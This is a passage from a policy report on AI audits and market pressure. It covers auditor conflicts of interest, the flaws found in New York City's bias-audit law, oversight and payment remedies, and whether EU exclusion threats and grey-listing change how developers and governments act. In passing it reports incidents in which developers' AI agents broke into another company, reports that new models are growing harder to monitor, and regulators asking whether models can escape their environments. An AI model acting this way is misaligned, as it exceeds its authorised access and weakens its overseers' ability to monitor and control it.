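Auditors of AI systems have the same incentive, because they also want to be hired again. The evidence from Gujarat that ordinary safeguards are too weak applies to them too. Gujarat already limited repeat audits, and auditors could lose their licences, but nearly a third of readings were still false.

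A regulator could also use the same method to detect misreporting, by checking whether scores cluster just above the required minimum. If fifty vendors had certificates under the 95% stroke standard and forty of them reported scores between 95% and 96%, B's health regulator should re-test some of the products. This would not work for a frontier developer's claim that its risk is "low", because that claim has no numerical limit for scores to cluster around.

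Re-checks are harder for frontier models in general. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get similar results, as should two that run the assistant on the same 4,000 records. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a model could help with a novel weapon, so a different conclusion would not prove that the first auditor lied. A re-checker could still repeat the measurements behind the conclusion and see whether the auditor left out any bad results.

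The number of companies also matters. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a one in five chance of a re-check, a team with 15 plants would have a 3.5% chance of avoiding re-checks altogether. An auditor whose only client was a frontier developer would have an 80% chance. Because there are so few frontier developers, an overseer should re-check part of every audit, which would still cost little compared with the developers' revenues.

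Random assignment also needs several auditors to choose from. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, but few organisations can examine a frontier AI developer. An auditor might need months to learn how the company works, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

Evaluators that fear losing access to a developer's systems also have a reason to soften their reports. METR and Transluce, for example, take no payment for their evaluations but need the developer's permission to carry them out. Removing this pressure would require a legal right of access, even if a common fund paid the evaluators' staff.

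### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was an early attempt to make AI audits compulsory. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

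In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the hiring tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their use meets any of these conditions.

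*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits by 11 auditors. About 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors did publish unfavourable numbers. But some of the work was nearly worthless, including at least one audit in which the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another auditor gave tools a pass or a fail, and the paper found no published fails, even though some of that auditor's audits lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. The absence of fails could have an innocent explanation, since an employer might drop a tool that failed before publishing anything.

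New York City's consumer and worker protection department was supposed to catch bad audits. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the department.

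Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that at least one of the 17 potential violations the comptroller found concerned auditor independence. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

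These findings are better evidence about enforcement than about how often auditors hid bad results, which they can't show because nobody repeated the auditors' tests on the tools. An employer in New York had little reason to pay for a careful audit when the city was unlikely to notice a careless one.

### Auditors' complaints about the White House Accord

Under the White House Accord, six companies are to hire outside auditors, but the Accord does not name any (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she complains that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might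 hire a firm that had helped to design the controls it was assessing, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, also calls for rules. It argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't".

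Established audit firms would profit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, so governments should be wary of letting them set the qualifications for auditors. But the complaint about undercutting fits the evidence from Gujarat, where plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the samples. Legislation has not solved the shortage of auditors. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) describes the Illinois law as requiring an audit from a profession that does not exist.

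### Oversight, disclosure and cooling-off periods

After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. This private nonprofit decides which firms may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Such a body would make dishonesty riskier, as the re-checks did in Gujarat, but under the American model companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left this requirement out of the law that created the PCAOB.

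Accreditation works earlier, by keeping incompetent firms out. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties, so a firm good at checking office procedures could not automatically sign off on a weapons test. But accreditors usually charge the firms they accredit, which creates the same conflict of interest one level up. Each EU country reduces this conflict by having a single national accreditor, so certifiers can't easily shop around at home.

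Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. This would reveal when an audit firm earns far more from advising a developer than from auditing it. Disclosure by itself is probably the weakest remedy. In Gujarat, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all knew who paid for the audits and agreed that the results were unreliable, but the system continued.

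Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. Without one, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to soften their findings. But the field has few experts, and a long wait could keep many of the best-qualified people out of auditing. A ban on auditing one's own recent employer would exclude fewer of them than a ban on auditing any AI company.

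### Changing who pays

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. An insurer could hire the auditor, since the insurer loses money if the auditor misses a fault that later leads to a claim. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from credit ratings that it matters who pays. It compares two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. But an insurer may want to keep the auditor's findings to itself, and the hospital also needs to know about the faults.

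A common fund would be closer to the Gujarat system. Every developer would pay a levy, and the body running the fund would choose the auditor, pay it a fixed fee and arrange re-checks. The auditor should also send its full report to a regulator and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not withhold it.

Each remedy becomes more difficult when the developer is in country A and the auditor is in country B.

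| Remedy | How it could work across the border | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | B's overseer inspects the auditor's files in B | It needs A's consent to re-check the work at the developer |
| Accreditation | A recognises B's accreditation of the auditor | Recognition gives the auditor no right to enter the developer's offices |
| Disclosure of fees | B rejects any report without a list of payments | B cannot easily trace payments made through other companies in A |
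| Cooling-off period | B rejects a report if the lead auditor recently worked for the developer | B has little control over an auditor who later takes a job in A |
| Payment by insurers | An insurer in B hires the auditor before covering hospitals | The developer can refuse to take part |
| Common fund | Several countries collect the levy and assign auditors together | A may object to an auditor from a rival country |

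Financial auditing has already had this kind of dispute. For years, China prevented the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, from fully inspecting Chinese firms that audited US-listed companies. The PCAOB obtained full access in 2022, after Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges if inspections remained blocked. Country B could not make a comparable threat against Country A without partners.

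A shared fund would also spread the cost. If ten countries of B's size shared a $1 million audit and $200,000 of re-checks, each would charge the developer $120,000. That is less than the $200,000 annual profit the developer earns from each country in the earlier example.

The fund could then draw an auditor at random from a list that all ten countries accepted. The developer might reasonably ask to exclude a firm that advised one of its competitors. But if the developer could strike off all but one name, it would be choosing its own auditor again.

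## Does the threat of losing a market change what others do?

A shared fund that assigns auditors works only if the developer would rather accept the auditor than lose its sales in ten countries. Market laws such as the EU AI Act likewise depend on developers preferring compliance to losing the market. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries also depends on the threat of exclusion, which they expect to give every government a reason to join.

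The threat of losing a market could have three effects. A company might follow a rule only in the market where it applies (local compliance), or it might apply the same practice to customers everywhere (worldwide adoption). Other governments might also write the rule into their own law (legal copying). Local compliance in Europe does little for people elsewhere, so hopes for an international standard depend mostly on worldwide adoption and legal copying.

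### When a company applies one rule everywhere

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions under which companies adopt one market's rules worldwide. The market must be too valuable to abandon, and the companies in it must also sell elsewhere. Its rules must be stricter than other countries', and its regulators must be competent. Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or less useful. Keeping a separate version for the rest of the world must also cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

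Whether the last condition holds depends on the rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer earns €300 million a year in the EU before compliance costs. Complying with a new rule in the EU costs €50 million, and complying everywhere would cost another €20 million. If the rule affects training, a separate version for other countries might need a second training run costing €60 million, so the developer would train one compliant model for everyone. If the rule only requires a label on AI-generated images, a second version might cost €2 million, so the developer would add the label only in the EU. If the developer earned only €40 million in the EU, it would leave, because complying would cost more than it earned there.

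Safety rules in the EU could also help people in other countries. To prevent theft, a developer has to protect every copy of a model's weights, and from a test done for EU regulators it also learns about the same model used in another country. But hospitals there benefit from the test only if the developer acts on the result everywhere or shows it to them.

### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote three months before the release of ChatGPT, when the draft AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread beyond the EU through both companies and legislatures. In the same year, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* instead predicted a limited Brussels effect.

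| Forecast by Siegmann and Anderljung | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply some rules for high-risk products outside the EU, for example to medical devices | Untested, because the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Developers of general-purpose models may build them to suit EU requirements | Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code, but its effect on their models is unclear |
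| Other governments will adopt some EU-inspired rules | Partly right, though several large economies chose lighter rules |
| China is more likely than the United States to copy the EU | Doubtful; three US states have frontier laws with duties like the EU's, while China has built its own filing system |
| The United States is unlikely to have stricter laws than the EU | Right about federal law so far, but Illinois will require annual outside audits |

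Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide adoption was particularly likely for large American companies selling high-risk systems. Nobody has had to comply with the rules for those systems yet, so it is too early to tell whether the main part of the forecast was right.

### How developers have answered the AI Office

Developers of general-purpose models have had to deal with the AI Office, and most have cooperated. The European Commission says it spent the year before August 2026 receiving information from developers and discussing how they could improve their practices. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, calls that period very cooperative. The August letters, titled "Simple request for information", contained extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

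The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also replied to questions about the summer's incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing their answers on 6 December, and that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. The sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research.

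So the threat has been enough to get letters answered, but it is harder to tell whether it has made any model safer. According to Uuk, the Commission's November questions about what the two companies had changed also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers would be useful evidence if the Commission published them, but they would not show that the EU had caused the changes. A developer whose agents have broken into another company has many other reasons to improve.

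The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, has a longer record. Its main duties for these platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously because of them.

In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok over a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU. The promise did not cover other countries. This fast but local compliance is what we would expect from the cost argument when a feature is easy to switch off in one region.

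### What companies say about the AI Act

In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the EU's code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI may not have had to change its practices to align with the code, since it had a safety framework before the code existed. The strongest evidence of the Act's influence outside Europe would be a specific practice that a developer introduced because of the Act and then used elsewhere.

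Company disclosures show that foreign companies are paying attention to the EU AI Act, but not that they comply with it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. Many of them presumably sell in Europe and would have to follow the Act there anyway.

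*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the EU's AI Act in the privacy policies of AI developers. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly, in a supplementary document. The same policies widely used terms from the GDPR, the EU's 2016 privacy law. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, because developers wouldn't normally describe tests for biological weapons in a privacy policy, and the study came out nine months before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act. But it suggests that a Brussels effect in privacy won't automatically carry over to AI.

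### Products delayed or withheld

Companies have sometimes kept products out of the EU, at least for a while. Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones there until April 2025, citing EU competition rules. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its image-handling models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there.

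None of these companies gave the AI Act as its main reason, so the cases are better evidence of how easily suppliers can divide their markets than of the Act's influence. The Llama licence also made a large exception for Europeans using finished products that contained the models. A hospital in the EU could therefore buy an assistant that a vendor in country A had built on Llama 4, even though a European vendor could not lawfully build the same thing.

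Losing access to a market can also make a company change quickly. Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form that Europeans could use to object to the use of their data in training. The demands were easy to meet, and other European regulators were watching. The case doesn't show whether the threat would have worked for a much harder demand, such as delaying a new model by six months.

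### Laws that follow the EU and laws that avoid it

Other countries have copied the EU's AI law unevenly. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the clearest follower, with two laws that echo the EU's approach, but cites analysts who doubt that Peru has the regulators to enforce them. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but this is weak evidence that the threat of losing the EU market changes what countries do, because Norway takes part in the single market and has agreed to adopt many EU laws.

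Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill based on levels of risk in December 2024, after industry weakened some of its provisions. Canada's similar bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk but left out compulsory outside checks and large fines. Britain, Japan and Singapore have preferred guidance or voluntary frameworks.

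CEPA lists several reasons why governments hesitate to copy the EU AI Act. The Act is complicated, combining product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. It requires a lot of spending before a product goes on sale. Many governments also expect more benefits than risks from AI, whereas most already agreed on the need for privacy when they copied the GDPR. A country that wants to attract AI companies may see a lighter law as an advantage over Europe.

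The EU can also influence other countries indirectly. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts it as a Brussels effect when a country adopts an international agreement that the EU helped to shape. Switzerland, for example, rejected the AI Act's approach but plans to put the Council of Europe's AI convention into its own law. The convention is much looser than the Act, so adopting it spreads the EU's principles better than its duties.

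CSIS found that the American state laws resemble the EU code mostly because the same people worked on both, so fear of losing the European market seems to have had little to do with them. EU leaders don't appear to think that fear is enough to change what other countries do. After the US midterm elections, they renewed their push for a global agreement through the G7, G20 and UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

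### What grey-listing does to money and laws

The certification proposal would put pressure on governments, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has done for decades with its lists of countries that control money laundering poorly. Researchers disagree about how much being listed costs a country.

In the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They used machine learning to study 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017.

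*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) analysed records from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. Countries added to the grey list between 2010 and 2015 received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The paper found little sign of an effect on trade. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of blacklisting on bank flows across 126 countries.

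These studies measured different flows, so they don't strictly contradict one another. Grey-listed countries also tend to have other problems that scare off investors, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of those problems from the effects of listing. It seems safe to conclude that listing often hurts a country, but not that any particular country will lose 7.6% of GDP.

Governments do respond by passing laws. Pakistan, which FATF grey-listed in 2018, passed new laws and completed 34 required actions before coming off the list in 2022. FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations by 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But nearly all of the 120 countries it had assessed in depth still scored low or moderate on how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering in practice.

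An experiment showed the gap between law and practice more directly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails asking firms in over 180 countries to set up anonymous companies. International rules require these firms to identify a company's owner. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for none at all.

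Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms did particularly badly. Tax havens had faced years of threats over financial secrecy. The United States had helped make those threats, and no other country could credibly cut it off from the world's banks. The experiment did not test whether the threats caused the difference, but its results are consistent with that explanation.

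Threats also stop working once a country has little left to lose. FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011 without getting it to reform.

### Airlines and ships

If a country fails the US aviation authority's assessment, its airlines can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones. Mexico failed in May 2021, while its airlines were competing hard for American passengers. It changed its aviation law and regained a passing rating in September 2023.

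Thailand lost its American rating in December 2015, just after Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States, and did not regain it until April 2025. A separate warning from the UN's aviation agency had led nearby countries to restrict Thai airlines, and Thailand cleared that warning in October 2017. Thailand seems to have fixed problems faster when its important markets demanded it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only two countries and the American rating may have required more work.

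Port inspections show that pressure can improve a single product. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that a ship usually had fewer faults at its next inspection. But owners who fear inspection can register their ships in a more lenient country, and tankers carrying oil under sanctions have changed flags repeatedly or sailed under false ones. An AI developer might likewise move its legal headquarters, although moving its staff and data centres would be much harder than re-registering a ship.

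### A few large suppliers

A few companies make most of the leading models, so a regulator can question each of them, as the AI Office has begun to do. FATF, by contrast, has to influence thousands of banks through their governments.

But a small number of suppliers also weakens the threat to exclude one. When banks avoid a small grey-listed country, their other customers hardly notice. If the Commission withdrew OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, European businesses would lose tools they use every day, while their American competitors would keep them. The developer knows this, so it would find a threat to suspend one new model while older versions stay on sale easier to believe than a threat to remove them all.

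Suppliers can also switch services on and off by region, as OpenAI did in Italy. This lets them comply locally and cheaply, with less need to adopt the same rules worldwide. Regional switching is less suited to separating people by nationality, so the American export order of June 2026 had a more immediate worldwide effect than anything the EU has yet done under the AI Act.

### Open-weight models

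A threat to stop sales means little to a developer that gives its model away. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Italy's dealings with DeepSeek, which makes some of them, went differently from its dealings with OpenAI. In January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download DeepSeek-R1 and run it on their own computers.

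A year later, though, DeepSeek promised Italy's competition regulator clearer warnings that its answers could be wrong. Some Chinese developers also have more to lose than DeepSeek did. Alibaba publishes open-weight models but also sells cloud services in Europe, so the Commission could threaten its revenue there.

Where the developer is out of reach, a regulator can turn to the companies that distribute or use the model.

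| Whom a regulator can reach | What it can require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that host model files | Removal of a dangerous model | Earlier downloads and copies on foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | An end to offering the model as a service | People who run it on their own machines |
| App stores and internet providers | Removal of an app or blocking of a website | The downloadable weights |
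| Vendors that build products on the model | Evidence that the finished product is safe | Products that nobody submits for approval |
| Hospitals, banks and other licensed users | Use of approved products only | Criminals and private individuals |

Cloud companies are probably the most useful of these. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek-R1 to their customers in the same week that Italy acted against the app, and both have large European businesses to protect. Vendors matter too, but they can't always take the developer's place as the responsible party. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most vendors use far less, so they would be responsible only for their own product, leaving nobody responsible for the model inside it.

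Many governments would need to build these controls first. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for open-source AI, data and supply chains. The share was similarly low for deployment controls.

Such controls could keep an untested open-weight model out of B's hospitals, but they could not stop criminals from using it. Market pressure therefore works better against careless sellers than against deliberate misuse, the main danger in releasing a highly capable model's weights.

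### Who would give way

The threat should work best on developers with large sales in the market, business customers who want legal certainty, and one main model for the whole world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fit this description, and all three signed the EU code. They will probably accept reporting, documentation and outside tests, which cost little compared with their sales. There is no evidence so far that they would accept a long delay to a release. Companies whose features are easy to separate will tend to make a European version. Meta's choices suggest that a large company can also refuse a voluntary code or hold a product back.

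The threat of losing a market probably has little effect on developers that sell nothing there, or on how a company handles models it uses only for its own research. It might even encourage a developer to keep its strongest model internal for longer.

The governments most likely to respond are those of small and middle-sized countries that depend on foreign trade and can't easily retaliate. Some will pass the required law but enforce it weakly. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which have large home markets and can retaliate. A group that excluded uncertified countries would therefore probably change the law fastest in countries that train no frontier models. That would still have some value, because a developer trying to escape strict rules at home would have fewer countries to move to.
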